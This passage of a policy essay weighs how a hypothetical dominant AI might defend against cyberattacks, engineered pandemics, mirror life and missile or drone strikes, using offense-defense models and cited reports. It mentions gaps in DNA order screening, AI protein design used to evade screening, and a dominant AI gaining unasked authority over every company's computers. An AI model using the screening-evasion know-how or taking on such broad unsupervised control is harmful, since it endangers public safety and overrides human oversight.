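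Formal verification cannot settle this disagreement. It can show that a program carries out an encryption method correctly, but today's public-key methods are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. A dominant AI would find most weaknesses first and could switch methods before others caught up. It could also combine two methods based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. But it might discover that every convenient method was weak. The one-time pad keeps messages secret without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages combined. Someone has to deliver that key in advance, so the defender would again have to move things around the physical world.

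### The arguments for each side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives nine arguments that favor defense, most of them about home advantage. Defenders build the networks that attackers have to enter, and they can monitor activity there, add computing resources where needed, and recover from damage. Attackers need time and have to get past every defense. They are outnumbered by defenders, risk escalating the conflict, and have a harder time getting help because they lack legitimacy.

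Attackers, however, need only one success, can easily find targets, and choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. Defenders have to keep their services running, deal with more bureaucracy, and cope with weaknesses that recur throughout their systems or that many defenders share.

A dominant AI would change some of these factors. Bureaucracy would matter much less if one actor could approve a repair everywhere, and home advantage would grow if that actor could redesign the networks from scratch. Attackers would have more to fear from escalation if the AI could identify them. But they would still choose the time and place, and one success might still be enough. Legitimacy could even start to favor the attackers. Police forces and companies now help each other against hackers because almost everyone sees hackers as criminals, but people who resented the dominant AI might see its attackers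 as a resistance movement and hide them.

A summary of the study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives two conditions under which defenders would gain more from AI than attackers. AI must reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders must keep up as people discover flaws faster. A dominant AI should meet both conditions wherever it is in charge. The summary also lists three risks: AI systems are often vulnerable themselves, they may concentrate too much control in one target, and removing manual controls leaves people with less to fall back on during an attack. A world that a dominant AI ran by itself would be an extreme case of all three.

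### Organizations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone object that people debating offense and defense assume that defenders invest in defense. Companies that don't, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late. These companies have mostly avoided harm because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. An attack that takes $10,000 of expert labor is not worth making on a company that would yield $2,000, but it becomes worth making if AI cuts the cost to $168. Murphy and Stone therefore expect many more attacks on trailing-edge organizations, and expect most of these companies to invest in defense only after suffering serious damage.

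Cyberattacks are harder to defend against when the attacker wants to extort a dominant AI, because being unprofitable would no longer protect a target. A small water company may have nothing worth stealing, but a weak actor could use it to threaten the people who drink the water.

A dominant AI could remove most of the causes that Murphy and Stone describe. It could provide the skilled labor itself and pay for repairs that benefit the public more than the company that needs them. If it had the authority to make changes without asking, it would not need to wait for an attack to persuade a board of directors. A government or company that commanded the AI might find that authority the hardest part to get, since it would mean entering every business's computers, including those in other countries. Once it had access, the AI could update software in days or weeks.

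Replacing old hardware would take longer. If a billion devices needed replacing and the AI's workers and robots could replace a million a day, this would take about two years and nine months. In the meantime, the AI could disconnect the devices or put a well-defended computer between them and the internet. Some machines would be useless without a connection, and an attacker with physical access could get around the barrier.

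The power to update everything is also a danger. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who took over a dominant AI's update system could do far more damage. The AI could limit the damage by updating a few machines first and by running different software in different places. Both precautions would delay urgent fixes, and the second would give the AI more kinds of software to check.

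Fast recovery may reduce a weak actor's leverage more cheaply than perfect security would. Suppose a region would lose 100 from a month without power, with the loss growing evenly over time, and backups could restore power within a day. A successful attack would then cause a loss of about 3.3. As in the earlier examples, suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of following through, and giving in would cause a loss of 2 by encouraging others. Even if the attack is certain to succeed, the expected loss from refusing is only about 1.7, so the defender should refuse any demand. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that many writers believe the effects of past cyberattacks have mostly been small and reversible.

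Backups help much less when the harm is permanent. They cannot bring back patients who died in the first hours of a blackout or make published medical records private again. An attack that physically wrecked generators could also leave a region without power until someone built new ones.

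## Biological attacks

A software patch can reach a million computers overnight, but people have to be vaccinated one at a time, while the disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because an attack could do great damage and would be hard to defend against. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people and was more hopeful that defenders could keep up with them.

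A defender can stop a biological attack at several stages. It can keep attackers from getting materials, detect an outbreak early, block the germ's path between people, and give people vaccines or treatments. (A dominant AI can't catch a disease itself, so this matters only if it needs or values the people who can.)

### Denying materials

Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen for misuse by comparing each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Screening has been patchy. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

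The United States adopted a stricter DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons. Anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, and those suppliers must use screening software that a government standards institute has verified. Benchtop DNA printers must block any job the software has not authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

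The White House issued the policy 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and a weak actor would probably be one of them. NTI wants Congress to extend the policy to every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States.

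Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets goals for 2030 of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen their orders and customers, and 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of those recognize dangerous sequences, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still get through about 28 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could avoid screening by ordering from them, so Sentinel Bio also wants companies to disclose little enough that attackers can't easily tell who would let an order through. A dominant AI could do better by providing free screening to every supplier and requiring them to use it.

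Screening software must also recognize dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a team at Microsoft had used AI protein-design tools to get past existing screening and had then fixed the gap. The bioengineer Drew Endy was not convinced that the fix would be enough, and did not know whether it is easier for an AI to design a new harmful molecule or to detect one. A dominant AI's detector would be much more capable than the weak actor's designer, an advantage that today's screeners lack. Google DeepMind has also tried watermarking proteins that AI designs, which helps only if the designer used a tool that adds the watermark. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes this approach as a proof of concept.

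None of this stops someone who already has the material or gets it elsewhere. Border agents have a second chance to catch it, but American agents have no standard protocols for identifying the suspect samples they can seize, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

Developers can also keep AI models from teaching people how to carry out biological attacks. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says the program adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will save the money by leaving such programs out. A RAND study covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) also recommends limiting access to the most dangerous biological data to legitimate scientists.

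Experts disagree about how much time is left to put these barriers up. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that it was already crossing critical ones.

### Detecting an outbreak

If cases double every 3 days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means that 32 times fewer people are infected when it is detected. PCR, the usual laboratory test for a virus, works only if the laboratory knows which virus to look for, so it would miss a new one. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in their samples and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common.

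*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much genetic sequencing the United States would need to catch a disease that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. Its example calls for reading 145 billion short fragments of genetic code a day from aircraft wastewater at ten major airports, plus 16 million longer fragments a day from nasal samples from 10,000 volunteers. This would not require much construction. Today's largest sequencing machines read tens of billions of fragments in a two-day run, so roughly a dozen might be enough for the airports. A dominant AI could probably set up such a network in months and would be very good at spotting unusual sequences.

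An alarm only helps if people respond. Patel and colleagues assumed that officials would act quickly and most people would comply, because they wanted to know whether the equipment itself could work. A dominant AI could act quickly, but people would still have to believe its warning about a disease that had not yet made anyone ill.

### Blocking transmission

The *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, because each round of infections is then smaller than the last.

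Measures that reduce transmission multiply together. Take a disease with a reproduction number of 6. Suppose that clean air halves transmission, respirators halve what remains, and isolating the sick cuts the rest by 40 percent. Then

6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

and the outbreak shrinks. For a disease that starts at 15, about as contagious as measles, the same measures give

15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.25

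and the outbreak grows. Together the measures cut transmission by 85 percent. The first disease needs a cut of more than 83 percent and the second a cut of more than 93 percent, so the same defense nearly removes one threat and leaves the other very serious.

Stopping an outbreak is more forgiving than searching for software flaws, where missing a single flaw may be enough to let an attacker in. The defender doesn't have to protect every person or building, because the outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. But even if the national average is below 1, it can still be 6 in a town where most people refuse to take part.

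How far the reproduction number is below 1 also affects the total number of cases. At 0.9, each initial case leads to 10 cases, counting itself, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. An attack that directly infected 1,000 people would therefore cause about 10,000 cases in total. At 0.5, it would cause about 2,000.

Evidence that clean air can halve transmission is thin. Laboratory and hospital studies are promising, but two recent randomized trials in nursing homes were disappointing. One tested lamps that shine germicidal ultraviolet light toward the ceiling, killing germs as the air circulates. According to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025), each zone had 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. The researchers did not count this difference of about 9 percent as a reduction. When they later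 pooled all the cycles, they found 0.32 fewer infections a week over the long run. According to The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care*, they concluded that the lamps could be a useful addition to other precautions.

The other trial compared 48 British nursing homes that were given portable air purifiers with 47 that were not. The purifiers had HEPA filters, which catch very fine particles. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the researchers found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter infections, although earlier work had found that such filters could remove up to 99 percent of the COVID-19 virus from the air. Joseph Allen, a Harvard air-quality scientist, objected that nobody knew how often the homes had switched the purifiers on. The University of Bristol, which ran the trial, said compliance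 was high. Alastair Hay, the lead researcher, defended the trial as a realistic estimate of what filters do in ordinary homes where equipment is hard to keep working.

A dominant AI could keep every filter running, so it might do better than a busy nursing home. It could also use *far-UVC*, a type of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe to shine directly on people and could therefore clean the air around them all day. Neither trial tested far-UVC. The UV trial put lamps only in common areas, and residents may have caught infections in bedrooms or from staff. Any device that cleans the air in only some places would have the same problem.

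To prepare for a fast-spreading lethal disease, Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling enough reusable rubber respirators for the vital workforce, with filters for both inhaled and exhaled air. They also recommend equipping vital workplaces with air cleaning equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour. They judge that physical defenses like these could plausibly protect the country until medicines arrive.

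Protective equipment has to be made before the attack. If a country needed 50 million respirators and its factories could make 5 million a month, producing them would take 10 months, while a disease doubling every 3 days would spread everywhere in less than four months. A dominant AI with many more factories could shorten the production time, and respirators can be handed out much faster than filters can be installed.

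### Buterin's estimate

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) estimated that measures already in development could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by 10 to 20 times. He roughly estimated a fourfold cut from cleaner air, a threefold cut from infected people learning immediately that they should quarantine, and a 1.5-fold cut from strengthening the immune defenses of the airways, which multiply to an 18-fold cut.

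Buterin wrote that a cut of this size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, which is true at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut lowers this to between 0.7 and 1, but a 10-fold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8.

The fourfold cut from cleaner air requires stopping 75 percent of all transmission. If 30 percent happens in homes and other places without equipment, even perfect air everywhere else would stop only 70 percent, a 3.3-fold cut. The nursing-home lamps achieved about a 1.1-fold cut within each cycle.

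The threefold cut from testing is also hard to achieve. Suppose that 80 percent of infected people learn of their infection and stay home, but a quarter of their transmission happens before they do. Testing then prevents 60 percent of transmission, a 2.5-fold cut. If only half of infected people learn of their infection and stay home, the cut is 1.6-fold. Researchers have tried rapid testing in a study of 20 Toronto nursing homes, some of which got their own PCR machines while the others kept their usual care. The benefit named in the title of CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* is far short of cutting spread by two thirds.

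If air measures cut transmission by a factor of 2, testing by 1.6 and immunity by 1.25, the combined reduction is a factor of 4 instead of 18. A reproduction number of 6 would then fall to 1.5, and one of 15 would fall to 3.75.

The multiplication also assumes that people who skip one measure are no more likely to skip the others. Suppose two measures each stop all transmission from their users, and half the population uses each. If the choices are independent, only a quarter use neither, and a reproduction number of 6 falls to 1.5. If the same half refuses both, it falls only to 3. People who distrust a dominant AI would probably refuse everything it offered.

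Buterin's figures were for technologies known in 2025, and the essay called them far from the theoretical limit. A dominant AI would have better tools and could put equipment in homes as well as offices. The estimate is best read as what a determined defender might reach after years of building, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a weak actor attacked before then.

### The race to a vaccine

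Vaccines protect people everywhere, including at home, but they take time to develop and test. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete full trials and win approval in a Western country took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

The next table starts with one infected person on day 0 and assumes steady doubling.

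| Doubling time | Cases by day 100 | Cases by day 326 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | More than the world's population | More than the world's population |
| 5 days | About 1 million | More than the world's population |
| 10 days | About 1,000 | About 6.5 billion |
| 20 days | 32 | About 81,000 |

Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the largest numbers mean only that the disease would have reached nearly everyone. With a 3-day doubling time, this happens around day 99. A vaccine ready on day 70 would arrive when about 10 million people were infected, and the disease would reach nearly everyone else within a month. That is too little time to vaccinate billions of people, whose bodies would then need about two weeks to respond.

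Measures that slow an outbreak without stopping it can still give defenders enough time to deploy a vaccine. Suppose each round of infections takes 5 days, so there are 20 rounds in 100 days. With a reproduction number of 2.25, one case leads to about 11 million new infections in the 20th round. If one more measure halved transmission, the reproduction number would be 1.125 and the 20th round would have about 11 new infections. The outbreak would still be growing, but slowly enough for a vaccine to arrive long before it had spread widely.

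The 100-day target for developing a vaccine starts when somebody identifies the disease, so any time it spreads unnoticed adds to the delay. A dominant AI could save little time on design, because that step is already quick. In 2020, Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest of the year. The AI could save more time by testing vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance and keeping factories on standby.

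Governments have not consistently built up this capacity. *The Defender's Advantage*, a blog essay by aghuff, criticizes the United States for revoking a national biomanufacturing order and retreating from mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can redesign most quickly, though it calls the retreat partly sound.

### RAND's five asymmetries

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., RAND, August 2025) identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Four favor the attacker, and the fifth barely favors the defender (summarized in Turner, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, 2025).

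Pathogens multiply by themselves, while vaccines must be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and distributed. A dominant AI could speed up most of those steps, but it would gain more by reducing the need to respond. Air filters and germicidal lamps that are already running work from the first day of an outbreak, even if no one has detected it yet.

Attack is also much cheaper than defense. In Turner's summary, making a pathogen costs perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams require billions in continuing spending. This difference matters least to a dominant AI. Suppose an attack costs $500,000 and the defense costs $50 billion a year, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. If the AI controlled a tenth of the world economy, or about $12 trillion a year, the defense would take about 0.4 percent of that. The cost would not rise much with the number of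 attackers, because the filters that stop one pathogen will also stop the next.

Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, while defenders must prepare for all of them everywhere. Superior intelligence helps defenders if they use it to find defenses that work against many pathogens at once. Counting every pathogen separately exaggerates the task, as it does with Majumdar and Chavan's families of attacks. An air filter can catch viruses without identifying them, although it does nothing about germs that arrive in food or water.

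Attackers can try repeatedly, and a single pathogen that gets past screening could cause a global catastrophe. This asymmetry is the hardest to remove because no amount of intelligence makes screening perfect. A dominant AI could still limit the harm by using transmission defenses to keep the reproduction number below 1, so that an undetected pathogen causes only a local outbreak. Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to find the attacker.

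Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues expected this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. A dominant AI would have far more resources than any attacker, but Pilz and colleagues' warning still applies, since a weak actor needs only enough ability to cause a disaster, however far behind it is.

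A dominant AI that built general defenses early could largely neutralize the cost asymmetry and reduce the problems of speed and variety. Repeated attempts would still be dangerous wherever those defenses were missing.

### Whether defense wins once built

Amodei argues for limited expectations of biological defense. A pathogen spreads on its own, but detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing large numbers of people quickly, and the response is rarely fast enough to prevent much of the damage. Until technology changes this, Amodei wants to rely mainly on prevention.

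Amodei also thinks that luck has played a part so far. Most people who want to kill at random lack the skill to cause a plague, and people with that skill usually have careers and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members, but it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve gas, which isn't contagious, and nobody on Amodei's list of skilled attackers used a contagious agent. An AI that could guide an ordinary person through causing a plague would remove this protection.

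The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people who could benefit from such an AI may not want to use it. The disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and takes months of patient work to prepare. Amodei considers these drawbacks weak protection against mass murder, since the motive has to arise only once. They protect better against extortion. A regime whose own people would catch the disease is less likely to release it if its demands are refused, and it has trouble convincing anyone that it would, so it has less leverage. A group whose members accepted death would not have that problem.

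Buterin, however, expects defenses to make a clean biological victory unlikely, and Patel and colleagues consider physical defenses feasible even in near-worst cases. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for paying at least as much attention to how AI can help biosecurity as to how it threatens it. Some of this work has begun, including OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, which *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* cites as part of a growing movement to speed up defensive technology. The title of a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), *Deterrence by Resilience*, reflects the logic of denial, in which an attacker gains little from striking a society that can absorb the attack. The RAND study that Axios covered also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

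Amodei is mainly describing a response that begins after the attack, and Buterin is describing equipment installed before it, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. They disagree about whether the equipment will be in place in time. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody in 2026 understands biology well enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that general scientific progress will bring that ability closer, because researchers cannot advance biology without also learning the dangerous parts. The exposure window opens if that knowledge spreads before defenses do.

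Unlike human scientists, a dominant AI could keep its biological discoveries to itself and hand out only the finished medicines, which would lengthen the capability lag. Doctors and patients would then have to trust medicines that nobody else could fully check, and people would give up a large part of science.

### Agents that do not spread, and attacks on crops

Some biological agents harm only the people directly exposed to them. Anthrax mailed to American offices in 2001 killed 5 people and infected 17 others. Amodei considers the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins the likely culprit. Agents like anthrax have a reproduction number of effectively zero, so measures that lower it don't help. Filters can still reduce exposure, and antibiotics can treat many bacterial diseases if doctors recognize them early.

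These agents are harder to stop but less useful for extorting a large opponent, because they harm only the people an attacker can reach. In the earlier terms, L is closer to 100 than to 10,000, so a defender can refuse even when the leak rate is fairly high. An attacker who could repeat the attack in many places would have more leverage, and the defender would have to rely more on catching the attacks.

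Crops are a different problem because filters can't protect open fields. Wheat, rice, maize and soybeans provide about two thirds of the calories people eat, and farmers plant large areas with closely related varieties. In 1970 a natural fungal disease destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared one inherited weakness. Seed companies had largely replaced the vulnerable varieties by the next year.

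A weak actor could exploit the same weakness, but the defender would have more time to respond than in a human pandemic. Hunger follows a bad harvest by months, and the world's grain stocks are roughly 30 percent of a year's consumption. If a disease cut harvests by 15 percent, stocks could cover the loss for about two years, as long as the countries holding them shared them. If it cut harvests by half, stocks would last about seven months. A dominant AI could plant more varied crops and quickly breed resistant ones, which would help within a few growing seasons. It could also build factories that make food without fields, but those would take longer.

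### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. All life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Mirror life* would be an organism made from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, and warns that mirror life could be catastrophic for human health and ecosystems.

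Living things recognize each other's molecules in a way that Amodei compares to a lock and key. Enzymes that break down ordinary bacteria might not fit mirror bacteria, so nothing on Earth could digest them, and they might spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on the planet. Amodei stresses that scientists are very unsure how hard mirror life would be to create and what it would do. But an AI much more capable than today's might find out how to make it sooner than human researchers would.

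Most of this section's defenses assume that a disease passes from person to person. A mirror bacterium that grew in soil or water would keep infecting people even if they never infected each other, so a reproduction number below 1 among humans would not end the threat. Patel and colleagues did not discuss mirror life by name, but they considered a pathogen that grows and persists in the environment. They proposed full-body suits and shelters that keep germs out by pumping in filtered air. They recommended building and testing prototypes, a much earlier stage than the stockpiles they wanted for ordinary pandemics. Shelters would save some people but would not protect farms or forests.

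Buterin left mirror life out of his estimate. He argued that it could not give an attacker a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend against it, but he did not explain how. A slow disaster gives a dominant AI time to respond, perhaps with drugs that work regardless of handedness or with other mirror organisms that eat the first ones. The second approach would mean releasing more mirror life.

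Prevention looks more promising, because mirror life doesn't exist yet and would be very difficult to make. A dominant AI could watch for the few kinds of research that lead to it and supply useful products, such as mirror-image medicines that last longer in the body, without letting anyone build a whole organism. Scientists have begun trying to decide where such research should stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone agrees mirror life should not be made, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult, partly because related research has legitimate uses.

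A weak actor that threatened to release a mirror organism would be threatening itself as well as everyone else. Few extortionists would want to carry out such a threat, but the loss L would be everything the defender protects, so even a small chance of a successful attack could give the weak actor leverage. Defenses built after the threat arrived would probably come too late to remove that leverage.

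## Missiles, drones and smuggled nuclear weapons

Unlike a germ, which multiplies after its release, a nuclear warhead destroys one place, and an attacker has to get it there. The defender can try to destroy the warhead before it leaves, shoot it down on the way, or find it at the border. A single warhead that gets through could kill a million people if it explodes over a major American city, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

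### The cost of stopping one more weapon

The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what a defender must spend to stop one more weapon with what the attacker spends to send it. The term comes from the Cold War debate over missile defense. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The ratio is 10 to 1, so an attacker with the same budget as the defender can win by building more missiles.

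That example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile, but interceptors often miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a formula for this from the military analysts Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at, and Q is the chance that a missile hits its target if nothing stops it. The table uses Q = 1 and P = 0.8.

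| Interceptors per missile | Average hits from 10 missiles | Average hits from 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.00064 | 0.0064 |

If both sides build ten times as many weapons, ten times as many missiles get through. With three interceptors per missile, an attack with 100 missiles has a 55 percent chance of landing at least one. To keep the average number of hits below 0.01, the defender needs six interceptors per missile against 100 missiles, or 600 in all. Against 10 missiles, it needs five per missile, or 50 in all.

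A very rich defender facing a small arsenal is therefore in a good position. Each additional interceptor per missile cuts the expected hits by a factor of five, so the defender's costs grow only a little faster than the arsenal. At Pimpale's prices, 50 interceptors cost $500 million and the 10 missiles cost $10 million. That 50-to-1 ratio would ruin a defender no richer than the attacker, but a dominant AI that controlled a tenth of the world economy would take in $500 million about every 20 minutes.

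### Decoys and shared failures

The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently and that the defender knows which objects to shoot at. The American Physical Society report gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Its panel of physicists asked whether the United States could stop one long-range missile from North Korea, or ten launched in quick succession. They judged that the capabilities of current American systems were low and would probably stay low for 15 years.

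Decoys are the main reason long-range missiles are hard to stop. A long-range missile's warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and with no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A defender who can't tell them apart has to shoot at everything. If each of 10 missiles releases 10 convincing decoys, the defender faces 110 objects and, at five interceptors per object, needs 550 interceptors instead of 50. America's current interceptors cost about $70 million each, so the extra 500 would cost $35 billion, presumably far more than the 100 balloons would.

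Superior intelligence would help a defender design better sensors and interpret their readings, but the defender still could not tell a warhead from a decoy that looks the same to every sensor. The atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only in roughly the last 10 seconds before impact. A defense that waits until then can protect only the area around it, such as one city, so the defender would need one at every place worth attacking.

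Firing more interceptors also doesn't help if they all share a flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance that every interceptor will miss for the same reason, an attack with 100 missiles will land about one on average, however many interceptors the defender fires. The formula gives an average of 0.0064 for six interceptors per missile.

The American system for stopping long-range missiles has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. It has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 10 missiles. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success, independent of the others, there would still be a 34 percent chance that at least one missile got through. The real chance is probably higher because the testers chose favorable conditions. Only two tests used a target that imitated a long-range missile's warhead, and none up to 2021 included realistic decoys.

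Showing that a better system had a leak rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 successful tests, which would cost $210 billion at $70 million per interceptor. The tests would also have to include the enemy's decoys, which the enemy would try to keep secret.

### Golden Dome

A defender can avoid most decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. For current long-range missiles, this phase lasts three to five minutes, so the interceptor must already be nearby. Golden Dome, a missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025, would put interceptors in orbit for this purpose. But orbiting interceptors keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment.

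The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which together could engage only 10 missiles at once. Each lasts about five years before it falls out of orbit, so the United States would need to launch about 30,000 over the 20 years.

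The space layer therefore costs about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Even if each missile cost the attacker $1 billion, the defender would spend about 74 times as much. CBO expected that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

The administration has put the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion, though that figure may cover only part of the system. The program's director, a Space Force general, told lawmakers that outside estimates just "take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). New designs could be cheaper, but most of the satellites would still be in the wrong place to intercept any given launch.

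A dominant AI with a tenth of the world economy could afford CBO's version, which would cost $60 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of that tenth. A system ten times as large would cost 5 percent. The time needed to build the shield is a bigger problem. The American Physical Society panel notes that a shield against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, while other countries react to it immediately. During the years it takes to finish, they can build more missiles or weapons that go around the shield.

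### What recent wars show

Defenses against shorter-range weapons have done much better. In the first week of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iran fired 205 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates. The National (2026) reported that Emirati defenses destroyed 190 of them, 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. The defenses also shot down 1,110 of 1,184 drones.

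The same record would have been catastrophic if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads. Only about 1 percent of them landed in the country, but at that rate an attack with ten nuclear missiles would have a 9 percent chance of landing at least one. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes widely reported damage and disruption that conventional weapons caused in the Gulf despite high interception rates.

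The defenses were also expensive. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, another think tank, told Semafor that the Emirates spent roughly $20 to $28 shooting down drones for every $1 Iran spent on them. According to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Iran sent its drones in large waves less to cause direct military damage than to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up costly interceptors. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post estimated that the Emirates and Kuwait may have used about 75 percent of their American Patriot interceptors. Rich countries like these can run out of interceptors long before they run out of money.

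Ukraine has faced the same problem for longer and found a cheaper answer. Russia attacks it with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode. Air Force Times (2026) puts the cost of a Shahed as low as $35,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at over $3 million, a ratio of about 85 to 1. Ukraine now sends small interceptor drones instead. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 and succeed 68 percent of the time on average, according to United24 Media, which cites President Zelenskyy. At $4,000 per drone, each success costs about $5,900, so Ukraine spends about $1 for every $6 that Russia spends. (This leaves out radars and crews.)

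Production of interceptor drones has grown quickly. The P1-Sun shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds between January and late April 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*, 2026). Ukraine's defense minister says interceptor drones doubled their share of Shahed kills in four months, while Russia was launching more Shaheds (Ukrinform, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*).

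One new kind of weapon therefore changed the cost-exchange ratio by a factor of about 500 within a few years. A dominant AI would presumably find such improvements faster, but its opponents can adapt too. Russia has modified some Shaheds to fire missiles at the aircraft that hunt them, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The foundation also reports that Ukraine intercepted about 30 percent of ballistic missiles in one month, compared with 70 to 85 percent of cruise missiles, which are slower.

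### Why defenders might saturate the sky with drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the difference between missiles and drones to persist as both sides spend more. They imagined a warship defended only by interceptor missiles. To reach saturation, the ship would need interceptors blocking every path to it. They doubted this was possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Without saturation, the formula applies, and growth on both sides helps the attacker.

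Crowded skies already cause air defenses to make mistakes. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during heavy Iranian fire, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Drones can hover in one place, coordinate closely, and attack several targets one after another. A large enough group could fill the air around a defended site and leave an attacker no gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this plausible but far from certain. They also noted that guns or other weapons might matter more than defensive drones.

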